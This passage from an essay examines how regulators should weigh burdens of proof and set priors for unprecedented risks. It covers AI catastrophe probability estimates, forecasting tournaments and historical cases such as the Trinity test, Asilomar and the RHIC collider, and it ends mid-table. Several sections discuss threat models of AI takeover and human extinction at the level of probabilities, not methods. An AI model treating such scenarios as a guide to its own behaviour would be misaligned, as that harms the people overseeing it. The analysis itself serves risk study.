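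The rule also leaves out how much harm a bad product would do. Suppose a company honestly thinks there is an even chance that its product is dangerous. The trial costs $50 million, approval is worth $1 billion, and the test passes 5 percent of dangerous products and 80 percent of safe ones. The company expects to gain $375 million by applying, so the test doesn't deter it. If the product passes, there is still about a 6 percent chance that it is dangerous. That may be tolerable for a heater, but it is about 60 times the threshold for a product that could do 1,000 times as much harm as good. A regulator judging such a product needs a stricter test than one that just deters companies that know their products are dangerous.

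### Thin evidence

A burden of proof may also ensure that there is enough evidence to decide on. Philosophers and lawyers have debated this using the gatecrasher paradox, which Kaye (1987), in *Apples and Oranges*, attributes to L. Jonathan Cohen. A thousand people attend a rodeo, but only 499 paid. The organizer sues one spectator and offers no evidence except these numbers. The probability that this spectator didn't pay is 50.1 percent, which satisfies a preponderance standard, but hardly anyone thinks the organizer should win. If these numbers were enough, the organizer could also win against each of the 499 people who paid.

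One diagnosis comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who distinguished the probability of a claim from the *weight* of the evidence, which is roughly how much relevant evidence there is. More evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds to the weight. Kaye illustrates this with a coin that may be biased. After six heads in ten tosses, the best estimate of the chance of heads is 60 percent. After 600,000 heads in a million tosses, the best estimate is still 60 percent, but we can be far more confident in it.

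Neil Cohen, another legal scholar, proposed building this confidence into the burden of persuasion. In his example, a company has to prove that a lost computer chip worked. It tested 100 chips from the same batch, and 51 of them worked. The 95 percent confidence interval for the batch's share of working chips extends below half, to 42.8 percent, so Cohen would have the company lose. Kaye objects that Cohen has misread the interval. If someone drew many samples, 95 percent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true share, but that figure is not the probability that the lost chip worked. In a similar case, Kaye calculates that the company would need at least 58 working chips out of 100, which seems much more than a preponderance requires.

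Kaye's answer to the paradox is that the organizer's failure to offer better evidence is suspicious. Witnesses or ticket records should be easy to find, so a court can treat their absence as evidence against the organizer. Suppose the organizer finds and presents further evidence against 30 percent of the spectators who sneaked in and none of those who paid. The absence of such evidence then lowers the probability that a spectator sneaked in from 50.1 percent to about 41 percent, and the organizer loses under the ordinary Bayesian rule. If no further evidence could be found, Kaye thinks it is "not at all clear" that the organizer should lose.

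I think this reply works for the rodeo, but it makes the result depend on how easily someone could have found more evidence. For an unprecedented technology, there may be nothing to find yet. Two products might each have an estimated 0.08 percent probability of serious harm, with one estimate based on the record of 10,000 very similar products, 8 of which proved harmful, and the other on an expert's guess. If the threshold is 0.1 percent and the regulator must make a final decision today, the calculation favors permitting both. The weight of the evidence matters more if the regulator can ask for further tests, because tests are much more likely to change the guess than to change the well-supported estimate. It also matters if the company chose the expert. A rule that requires a minimum set of data protects the regulator in both situations.

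In *The Burden of Proof in Civil Litigation*, Sanchirico (1996) gives a different reason to insist on certainty. Society may spend $100,000 on a hearing only to learn that the defendant owes $1. A court can't tell in advance which cases are worth hearing, but plaintiffs often have a good idea. If the court announces that plaintiffs will recover nothing unless they prove their case with enough certainty, those with weak or trivial cases won't sue. In the model, two plaintiffs whose claims have the same expected value can get different results, because the court is less sure what one of them deserves.

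Sanchirico concludes that decision theory alone can't explain why uncertainty should hurt one party more than the other. That conclusion is reasonable for civil suits, where an error in either direction is supposed to be equally bad, but a regulator already has a reason to treat the two errors differently when a product might do far more harm than good. The argument about costs still applies to regulators, since an agency with few scientists doesn't want to spend months on applications that were never going to convince it.

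Allen and Stein, in *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof*, think judges and jurors should ask which party's story makes the most sense, rather than use numbers. They would judge each story by how coherent it is, how well it explains the causes of events and how well it accounts for the evidence. They call this approach *relative plausibility* and think judges and jurors mostly follow it already. In their view, mathematical probability leads courts away from the facts of a case and toward general frequencies. The rodeo's ticket count illustrates this, because it fits every spectator equally well and explains nothing about the one in court. They also argue that Kaplow's proposal to set the required strength of evidence by its effects on social welfare is unworkable because courts would need a practically infinite amount of information.

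A Bayesian can answer that people judge a story's plausibility by their existing beliefs about the world, which a prior is meant to represent. The most plausible story is also a poor guide when a less plausible one involves a disaster, as with the chemical that was probably safe but had a 27 percent chance of causing some kind of harm. Allen and Stein themselves accept that probability can help policymakers judge how well a set of rules performs overall. Setting rules for a whole class of products is much closer to that than to deciding whether one spectator bought a ticket. Still, asking for a causal explanation is useful when there is no track record. An engineer who can explain why a heater can't overheat gives a regulator more reason for confidence than a few months without a fire.

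### People who disagree

People with different priors can all use Bayes' rule to update on the same evidence, but the rule doesn't determine whose probability should decide. Suppose a product can be sold only if its probability of harm is below 0.1 percent, and three officials who study the same data estimate that probability at 0.001 percent, 0.05 percent and 1 percent. The product stays off the market if they use the average, 0.35 percent, but goes on sale if they use the middle estimate. A burden of persuasion settles the matter without requiring anyone to change their mind. The company loses if it has to convince all three officials that the risk is below the threshold, and an objector loses if they have to convince all three that it isn't.

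Tetenov's rule avoids the problem in another way, by not using a prior. Officials who would never agree on how many products are bad might still agree on what a trial costs and what approval is worth. The rule protects a regulator against the worst possible mix of applicants. But Tetenov proves that a Bayesian regulator who thinks some applicants have good products would set a lower bar, accepting a few bad products to approve more good ones. The two approaches converge only as the regulator comes to believe that nearly all potential applicants have bad products.

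Tetenov thinks such pessimism can be reasonable, because anyone can come up with thousands of worthless ideas for, say, reforming schools. Regulators also never see the applicants whom existing rules deter, so they can't easily count them. The argument is weaker for a technology that only a few companies can afford to build.

People may also disagree because some of them get the benefits and others bear the risk. Suppose a chemical plant would bring its owners and customers $10 million, but would have a 0.5 percent chance of an accident that would cost a nearby village $1 billion. The expected harm is $5 million, which is less than the benefit, even though the villagers gain nothing from the plant and nobody asked them. They might reasonably say the company should have to prove to them that the plant is safe.

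A Bayesian could give triple weight to harm to people who haven't consented. The expected harm would then be $15 million, and the regulator would refuse permission. But the villagers may want a say in the decision as well as a more cautious regulator. If they accept a payment and agree to the plant, they no longer object, even though an accident is as likely and as damaging as before. The Bayesian can then drop the extra weight, but only because someone has already decided that the villagers were entitled to accept or refuse the risk.

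Moral philosophers have long thought that burdens of proof protect individuals in this way. Allen and Stein cite a reading of Immanuel Kant on which the burden of proof comes from a defendant's innate right to be considered beyond reproach unless they have wronged someone. Such a right is a reason to give somebody the burden of proof, but in disputes about a new technology it is often unclear whom the right protects, and so who should bear the burden. The villagers can object to being exposed to danger, but the company can reply that it hasn't wronged anybody yet. Refusing permission can also impose a risk on people who never agreed to it, such as patients who go without a medicine.

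### Winning by default

This gives people a motive to fight over the burden instead of the evidence. Gaskins complained that people in public debates claim to be right because nobody can refute them. He calls the burden of proof "the law's response to ignorance" and thinks skillful advocates exploit it the same way in court. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* also reports Allen's 1994 reply that such arguments are legitimate in court, where someone has to rule, and that the burden of proof organizes the presentation of evidence. Both parties know the standards before the trial.

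Allen's reply is convincing for courts and for any agency that announces in advance what an applicant must prove, how strong the proof must be and what happens if it falls short. Gaskins's complaint seems mostly right about public arguments over new technologies, which usually have no such rules. Each side can pick the default that suits it and claim to have won when the other side fails to meet a standard nobody agreed on.

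People can misread even a fair ruling if they forget what it decided. A refused license doesn't show that the product is dangerous, just as an acquittal doesn't show that the defendant is innocent. If nobody knows how to test for the danger, the agency would have refused a safe product too.

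## How can anyone set a prior for a technology with no track record?

When a technology has no record of its own, anyone who wants a prior has to decide which older things it resembles.

### The reference class problem

The nineteenth-century English logician John Venn illustrated the difficulty with invented figures. Suppose living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis, and John Smith is an Englishman with tuberculosis. Both statistics are correct, but the first suggests he should stay away and the second suggests he should go.

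Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Smith should therefore use records of Englishmen with tuberculosis in Madeira, if they exist. Without them, the advice doesn't help him, because neither of his two classes lies inside the other. A new technology is usually in the same position, with several broad classes to choose from.

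Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem isn't limited to those who define probability as a frequency, as philosophers often assumed. Someone who counts equally possible outcomes has to choose how to divide them up. Someone who thinks probability measures how far the evidence supports a claim has to choose the evidence, and someone who thinks it is a physical tendency has to say which setup has the tendency. A pure subjectivist, who asks only that a person's probabilities be consistent with one another, avoids the problem but can't tell anyone which probabilities to have. Hájek concludes that probabilities are always relative to some condition. The probability of disaster given that something is a new invention can differ from the probability given that it is smarter than people, and both can be correct, so a regulator still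 has to decide which one to act on.

Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* that statistical tools can keep the reference class problem small for people who make many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. The tools can therefore help an insurer with a million customers, but not a government considering one unprecedented technology.

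### Laplace's rule

Suppose everyone agrees on a class, and no member of it has ever caused a catastrophe. The observed rate is zero, but zero is a poor estimate, since nobody would conclude from one safe flight that planes never crash. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a way around this, now called the *rule of succession*. He assumed that, before any cases, every rate of catastrophe from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. If the true rate is r, the chance of n cases in a row without a catastrophe is (1 − r)^n. Bayes' rule uses these chances as weights, and the weighted average of r is

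[1 / ((n + 1)(n + 2))] ÷ [1 / (n + 1)] = 1 / (n + 2)

The table applies this to the earlier example of a product that might do 1,000 times as much harm as good. In that example, the regulator should permit the product only if the probability of harm is below 0.1 percent.

| Comparable cases, none catastrophic | Prior probability of catastrophe | Evidence of safety the company needs |
|---|---|---|
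| 0 | 50% | 999 times likelier if the product is safe |
| 10 | 8.3% | 91 times likelier |
| 100 | 1.0% | 10 times likelier |
| 1,000 | Just under 0.1% | None |

If there are 10 comparable technologies, the company has to produce very strong evidence. If there are 1,000, the prior is already below the threshold, so the objector has to make the case. Two people can therefore disagree about who bears the burden of proof just because one counts only major technologies and the other counts every new product.

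The first row shows the rule's main weakness. With no cases, it gives any catastrophe a 50 percent chance because it starts with two possible outcomes. If someone divides the outcomes into "harmless," "harmful" and "catastrophic," the same reasoning gives one in three. The initial assumption matters less as cases accumulate, but even at ten cases, a common alternative that gives more initial weight to rates near 0 and 100 percent lowers the estimate from 8.3 to 4.5 percent.

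Laplace knew that his rule of succession was for people who had only a count of past events. He used it to calculate odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day, assuming 5,000 years of recorded sunrises, but added that anyone who understood why the sun rises would be far more confident.

### Which class does advanced AI belong to?

The blogger Scott Alexander gives two extreme answers in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen. If AI is another major invention, the extinction rate is about 0 percent, because none of the roughly one hundred major inventions since agriculture has killed everyone. If AI is a more intelligent successor to humanity, the rate is about 100 percent, because Alexander counts about a dozen such successions among our ancestors and says the new species wiped out the old one every time.

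*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff 2023) is the most thorough attempt to estimate priors between these extremes. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Inventions are perhaps the most obvious reference class for AGI. Freitas-Groff counts only those that would have seemed threatening in advance, and uses the alternative to Laplace's rule described above. The estimates run from 0.6 percent per invention, which the formula gives for about 80 threatening inventions, to 6.3 percent, which it gives for about 7. Since no invention has yet caused human extinction, the result depends almost entirely on which inventions would have seemed threatening.

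People compare AI with a new species because most arguments about its dangers concern intelligence, which other inventions don't have. Freitas-Groff's estimates of the share of species that die out when a more capable one arrives range from 0 to 67 percent, with a weighted average just under 7 percent. Biological extinctions may have quite different causes from anything AI would do. Alexander's 100 percent seems too high even for early humans. In a discussion of the survey, Freitas-Groff counted about 18 species in the human genus and thought *Homo sapiens* might have driven only one of them, the Neanderthals, to extinction, which would be about 6 percent.

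Others compare AI with weapons of mass destruction, because rival states might race to build it and a few people might use it to kill a great many. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, asks whether AI is more like search engines or nuclear weapons, which call for a global response. It is hard to say what counts as one case. If each kind of weapon is a case, then nuclear, chemical and biological weapons are three cases without a global catastrophe, and Laplace's rule gives a 20 percent chance of one from the next kind. If each year is a case, there have been 81 since 1945 without a global nuclear war, and the rule gives a 1.2 percent chance of one next year and 38 percent over the next fifty years.

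The remaining class is failed predictions of doom. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) argues that people have expected technology to destroy civilization so often, and these ideas have spread in such similar ways, that a common pattern is probably at work. It separates this from the question of whether any particular scenario is plausible, which seems right. If people would predict doom whether or not a technology was dangerous, the prediction has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it is evidence of neither danger nor safety and should leave the prior where it was.

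Critics of AI safety sometimes mention a single failed prediction, such as old fears about coffee. One example shows only that such fears can be wrong, but in a later post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggests that critics intend the example to remind people of the many other moral panics they have heard about.

### Why survival is weak evidence

As *Memetic Judo #1* points out, a prediction of human extinction can come true only once, and nobody would be left afterward to record it. Anyone who looks back at such predictions will therefore find that they all failed.

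Suppose that in some worlds each major invention has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and in other worlds inventions are harmless. After ten inventions, any historian in either kind of world will find that none has killed everyone. If we take the historian's existence for granted, this finding has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence about which kind of world the historian is in. Some philosophers object that the historian's existence is also evidence, since only 35 percent of the dangerous worlds would have lasted that long. Even if they are right, surviving ten inventions only about triples the odds that the world is the harmless kind.

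This matters much less for disasters that leave most people alive, because the survivors can record them. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1 percent of humanity within a decade, a rate of about 2 percent a year. For events that killed 10 percent, the rate is about 0.2 percent a year. If that rate continued, the chance of at least one by the end of the century would be about 14 percent. But that figure covers every cause, and most of the record predates computers.

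### Base rates and detailed stories

When there are good records, a base rate (the frequency in a reference class) often predicts better than careful thought about the case at hand. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people tend to underestimate the time and cost of their projects because they concentrate on the details of their plans. They can do better by asking how long similar projects took.

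Detail can also make a story more convincing while making it less probable. A story about an AI disaster might have five steps, each 70 percent likely if the earlier ones have happened. The whole story is then only 17 percent likely. Other stories could end in the same disaster, so the disaster may be more likely than any one story.

Cowen distrusts long arguments about AI risk. He thinks people who keep arguing will become more pessimistic, because it is easier to describe how everything could be destroyed than how it could all hold together. He calls extinction a distant possibility, like every other specific future. Alexander replies by imagining that a hundred-mile-long alien starship is approaching Earth. Someone could list a hundred things the aliens might do, only one of which is to kill everybody, but that wouldn't make the chance 1 percent, because adding more harmless possibilities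 to the list would lower the figure further.

On forums where people argue about such questions, critics call answering one reference class with another "reference class tennis." One long exchange was about cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Its prospects look much better if it is grouped with ways of reversing what doctors once considered death, such as CPR, than if it is grouped with promises of eternal life, which have a success rate of zero. *Multitudinous outside views* explains that people have to judge which events are similar before they can use a base rate, and that this judgment is as subjective as the ones the base rate was supposed to replace.

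Some participants suggested treating a comparison as only an analogy when the new case differs from the members of a class more than they differ from each other. By this test, past Christmas shopping is a good guide to how long this year's will take, but comparisons between superhuman AI and the four classes above are probably all just analogies. Unlike other inventions, superhuman AI can pursue goals, and unlike other species, it is designed by people.

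Analogies can still inform a prior if people use several and state the weight given to each. Freitas-Groff does this and gets priors for human extinction from AI by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03 to 4 percent, depending on the method. The result depends heavily on the weight given to the most alarming reference class, since anyone who gives a tenth of the weight to Alexander's 100 percent can't end up below 10 percent, however low the other estimates are.

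### Forecasts of AI catastrophe

Forecasters can give a probability without committing to one reference class. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants, who were either experts on particular risks or "superforecasters," people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Since nobody could collect a reward after human extinction, the organizers rewarded participants for predicting one another's long-term forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views.

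The institute later had a group who were concerned about AI and a group of skeptics look for the questions that divided them. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, the skeptics put it at 0.12 percent, and again neither group moved much toward the other. They found some questions that would be settled by 2030, but according to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the answer to one of the best of these was expected to narrow the gap by only about 1 percentage point.

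| Exercise | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Superforecasters 2.13%, AI experts 12% |
| 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters 0.38%, AI experts 3% |
| Later collaboration | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Skeptics 0.12%, concerned group 20% |
| 2026 expert panel | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years in an AI-related catastrophe, by 2100 | Experts 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

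Forecasters disagreed a lot around these medians. In the discussion of *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, a commenter calculated that the middle 90 percent of the tournament's estimates of AI extinction ran from about one in a million to 37 percent. Superforecasters and experts were much closer on catastrophes from any cause. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives their median estimates for such a catastrophe by 2100 as 9 percent and 20 percent respectively, on either side of the 14 percent that the historical record suggests. Perhaps they agreed more here because they had a record to start from.

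By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The superforecasters had badly underestimated AI progress. They gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Experts gave 8.6 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to what actually happened, compared with 24.6 percent for experts. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong...?* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate across all the subjects, and that accuracy was not correlated with beliefs about existential risk. The results therefore give little reason to trust either group's estimate of the chance of disaster.

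The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that between summer 2025 and spring 2026, both groups raised their estimates of how much AI will change society by 2040, and superforecasters raised theirs more. The newest risk estimates, in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, come from a May and June 2026 survey that asked panelists to imagine two futures. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the probability of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08 percent in the slow future and 1 percent in the rapid one. Much of the disagreement about risk may therefore be about how capable AI will become, which is easier to check than the chance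 of catastrophe.

Another survey seems to show far more alarm, but it defines catastrophe broadly. Noetel (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 international experts in three rounds in late 2025. They put the chance of a catastrophe within five years above 10 percent for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy, as IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains. A cyberattack could meet the financial criterion without killing anyone. Experts could therefore give 10 percent in this survey and less than 1 percent in the other without contradicting themselves.

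### Are such numbers any use to governments?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think governments should not rely on any of these estimates. They argue that a forecaster can convince a skeptic by counting past cases, calculating from a theory or asking for trust in their own judgment. They think counting fails because we can't infer from any earlier event whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Calculation works for asteroids, since scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and how governments will respond to it. That leaves judgment, and they call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers."

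A good track record wouldn't help much, because it can't show whether someone exaggerates very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never gives a figure below 1 percent. Under one standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be confident that the accurate forecaster would score better. The same rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to give a higher figure. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the people who estimate AI risk are a biased sample. Many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and those who think an AI catastrophe is likely may be more inclined to take up forecasting.

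The 2025 results support them on track records. The results give less support to their claim that superforecasters deserve more trust than AI experts, since the superforecasters did worse at predicting AI progress. The suspicion that the risk is exaggerated is also hard to test. Both groups underestimated AI progress, but someone can underestimate a technology and still overestimate the chance that it kills everyone.

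Narayanan and Kapoor also make the political argument that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Advocates of restrictions therefore have to justify their probabilities, while opponents don't have to justify a low one. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that would do some good even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development because they think these would probably increase the risk.

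A reader of their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can know that restrictions would increase it. The reader also thought that governments should choose policies that would help whether the risk is high or negligible. Hickman adds that "negligible" is also an estimate, but a vaguer one. Alexander makes the same complaint about Cowen's "distant possibility," which might mean 1 percent or 33 percent, and thinks people use such phrases to avoid defending a particular number.

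Refusing to state a prior doesn't remove it from the decision. In the worked example, a regulator who permits the product acts as though the probability of harm were below 0.1 percent. The regulator might permit it for another reason, such as a belief that governments may restrict people only when the evidence is good. That would be a burden of persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor are entitled to argue for one, but they have to defend it on political grounds, because bad estimates are no better evidence of safety than of danger.

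Others can also check stated numbers. In Hickman's example, a skeptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, then raises it to one in a thousand after a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, which the skeptic had thought only 1 percent likely. Those numbers are inconsistent, because a 1 percent chance of the attack and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe after it already give a chance of one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. Nobody could have found this mistake if the skeptic had said that catastrophe was "very unlikely" and would become "a real worry" after an attack.

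Another reader raised a difficulty that may be more practical, which is that a government deciding on a restriction needs to know how much it would change the risk. Scientists can estimate the danger from asteroids if people do nothing, and then estimate how much a defense would reduce it. AI has no clear "do nothing" case, because companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. The 2026 survey's comparison of slow and rapid progress comes closer to what a government needs. But even if the experts are right, a law that slows AI might not reduce the risk from 10 to 2 percent, because it could also change who builds the technology.

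### Using a range

If the evidence doesn't justify a single number, a forecaster can give a range instead, which philosophers call an *imprecise probability*. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends a related method that separates randomness from ignorance. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so the evidence supports rolling a star to a degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Up to four sides could have one, so the Plausibility of rolling a star is 4/6. Someone who had to give one probability might say 1/3, because one of the three sides they have seen has a star, but that would hide how little they know about the die.

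Two experts who both give a 25 percent chance of an AI catastrophe may mean different things. One might assign 0.25 to the evidence for a catastrophe and 0.75 to the evidence against it. The other might assign 0.001 and 0.003 and regard the remaining 0.996 as ignorance. Lohn wants policymakers to ask separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. The two answers show whether an estimate comes from evidence or from a lack of it, though they are not always the limits of a range of probabilities, especially when experts contradict each other.

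If a range of priors runs from 0 to 100 percent, evidence will never narrow it, because Bayes' rule can't change a probability of exactly 0 or 100 percent. Evidence helps with a narrower range, but the range may still include priors on both sides of the decision threshold. Freitas-Groff's priors, for example, run from 0.01 percent to about 17 percent. If the threshold is 0.1 percent, a regulator should permit the technology under the lowest prior and prohibit it under the highest.

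The burden of persuasion then matters much more than it does for a regulator with a single prior. A developer who bears the burden has to bring the whole range below 0.1 percent, which takes evidence about 200 times more likely if the technology is safe than if it is harmful. An objector who bears it has to bring the whole range above 0.1 percent, which takes evidence about ten times more likely if the technology is harmful than if it is safe. When neither side has evidence that strong, the regulator follows the default.

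## How were earlier first-of-their-kind risks judged?

Scientists have several times feared that their work would cause a disaster unlike any before it. They, or the people in charge of them, then had to decide whether to continue. The best-known cases concern the atomic bomb, genetic engineering, particle colliders and mirror bacteria.

### Igniting the atmosphere

Before the first atomic bomb test in July 1945, physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. If it were hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, the energy released might fuse neighboring nuclei, and the reaction might spread until the whole atmosphere had burned. The people who raised the risk also had to assess it, and they did so in secret. Their calculations satisfied the project's leaders, who went ahead with the test. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the full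 argument in a report in 1946, after the test.

The physicist Adrian Kent discusses that report in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), a review of several such cases. According to Kent, the report gives convincing reasons, based on well-established physics, why the reaction would not spread. It also mentions a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and recommends further work because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis. It doesn't estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

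A number first appeared in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project. She reported that Compton had decided to stop if the chance of a global catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and that the calculations came out slightly lower. Kent can't see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. Hans Bethe, a key figure in the original work, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large." But Compton never corrected the article, so Kent infers that he did give Buck the figure and thought three in a million was about the highest risk the war effort could justify.

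About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Someone might accept that in a war killing tens of millions. If Compton did use the figure as a decision threshold, nobody outside the project could dispute it until long after the test.

The physicists seem to have been right about the atmosphere, but weapons designers at the same laboratory later made a serious mistake. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes the Castle Bravo test of 1954, which the designers expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because lithium-7, whose contribution their model left out, supplied most of the energy. The fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and killed a fisherman on a Japanese boat.

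### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to put genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them feared that an engineered virus or bacterium might escape from a laboratory and cause a new disease. In July 1974, a group led by the American biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments until someone had assessed the hazards. The group acknowledged that the danger was only potential. The default for these experiments changed from proceeding to waiting, but only because researchers agreed to cooperate.

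In 1975, geneticists met at the Asilomar conference center in California to work out rules. The historian Luis Campos calls the meeting "incredibly messy and human" in Ornes (2026), *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, though it is now known as a model of scientific self-government. Nobel laureates argued on both sides, and hardly anyone discussed the people an accident would affect. Campos says the participants started setting guidelines only after lawyers mentioned liability. In June 1976, the U.S. National Institutes of Health issued rules that sorted experiments by risk and matched them to levels of laboratory containment.

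When the US National Institutes of Health set rules for recombinant DNA research, nobody calculated the probability of a disaster. The rules roughly matched precautions to the suspected hazard, so researchers could do the mildest experiments in fairly ordinary laboratories but needed much more secure ones for others. Researchers learned from the permitted work, and from the late 1970s the institutes loosened the rules in stages as the feared accidents failed to happen. This approach depends on early accidents being noticeable and small enough to contain.

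The later loosening doesn't show that the pause was a mistake. Berg and his colleagues couldn't have known in 1974 what several years of experiments would reveal, and they asked researchers only to delay some of the work.

### Particle colliders

In 1999, *Scientific American* published a letter about whether a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), might create a dangerous black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it would not, but he mentioned the possibility that it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks, which ordinary atoms don't have. If a strangelet were stable and negatively charged, it might attract atomic nuclei and convert them into more strange matter until it had consumed the Earth.

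Wilczek called this "not plausible," but his reply set off a wave of questions in the media (Johnson 2009, *The Black Hole Case*). Brookhaven's director then asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a report. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Busza, Jaffe and colleagues 1999) found that established physics "firmly excluded" a catastrophe and concluded that there was no reason for delay. The laboratory that wanted to run the collider had therefore chosen the people who judged its safety. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) adds that a delay could have benefited CERN, the European physics laboratory.

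Besides their theoretical arguments, the four physicists cited the Moon's survival as evidence of safety. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been striking the Moon for 4.5 billion years and causing collisions much like those planned at RHIC. A panel at CERN instead used the observed rate of exploding stars. It concluded that the chance of RHIC quickly destroying the Earth during the collider's ten-year life was below 1 in 50 million, and called this limit "safe and stringent."

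The Moon's survival is weaker evidence that RHIC is safe than it seems. On the reviewers' most cautious assumptions, if RHIC were certain to make a deadly strangelet, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 on the Moon, and the Moon would almost certainly have been destroyed. But if RHIC had a 1 in 10,000 chance of making one, cosmic rays would have made only one on average, and the Moon would have had a 37 percent chance of surviving. Its survival is therefore only 2.7 times more likely if the collider is safe than if it carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of destroying the Earth. The first version of the review described that level of risk as leaving "a comfortable margin of error."

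After Kent criticized this, the reviewers refined their calculation, which lowered the most cautious limit to 1 in 100,000. They also removed the reassuring language and said they weren't trying to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent notes in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that they now accepted that all the limits based on observation would fail if strangelets had certain unfortunate properties.

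Kent mainly objected that nobody had compared these limits with the size of the harm. With 6 billion people alive, a risk of 1 in 50 million means 120 expected deaths, and a risk of 1 in 100,000 means 60,000. Kent doubted that any government would authorize a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. A regulator who compares expected harms and benefits has to multiply the probability by the world's population, though the leader of the CERN panel called doing so "absurd".

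Kent also looked at British rules for a more familiar danger, nuclear waste, which allowed at most a one in a million chance per year of an accident that would typically kill about five people. A catastrophe that killed everyone would be about a billion times worse, so a consistent limit would be around one in a million billion per year (10^-15). Counting the future generations who would never be born made this limit about 10 million times stricter.

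People involved in policy at both laboratories had discussed a looser standard, under which a man-made extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk from asteroids, which is perhaps one in a billion per year. Kent replied that an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year couldn't justify those deaths by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes.

These criticisms don't show that RHIC was dangerous. The figures were upper limits, and Kent stressed that the true risk might well be zero. He also accepted that the benefits of an experiment could justify some risk. He objected that the laboratories had tried to meet the burden of persuasion using only evidence from the Moon and the stars, which fell far short of any reasonable standard. The Brookhaven reviewers later said their theoretical arguments were enough without this evidence. Kent thought that might be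 defensible, but the U.S. government had authorized RHIC partly on the basis of the original review, and he knew of no attempt to have the government reconsider. The collider started up in 2000 without causing a disaster.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

Even a sound-looking theoretical argument can contain a mistake. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the claim that the safety argument is sound. Ord and colleagues point out that a safety report estimates only P(X given A), while the total probability is

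P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

Suppose a report argues that the risk is one in a billion, but one such argument in a thousand is wrong. Suppose also that if this argument is wrong, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The last term is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. The table keeps these assumptions and varies only the calculated risk.

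| Risk calculated in the report | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 1 in 100 |
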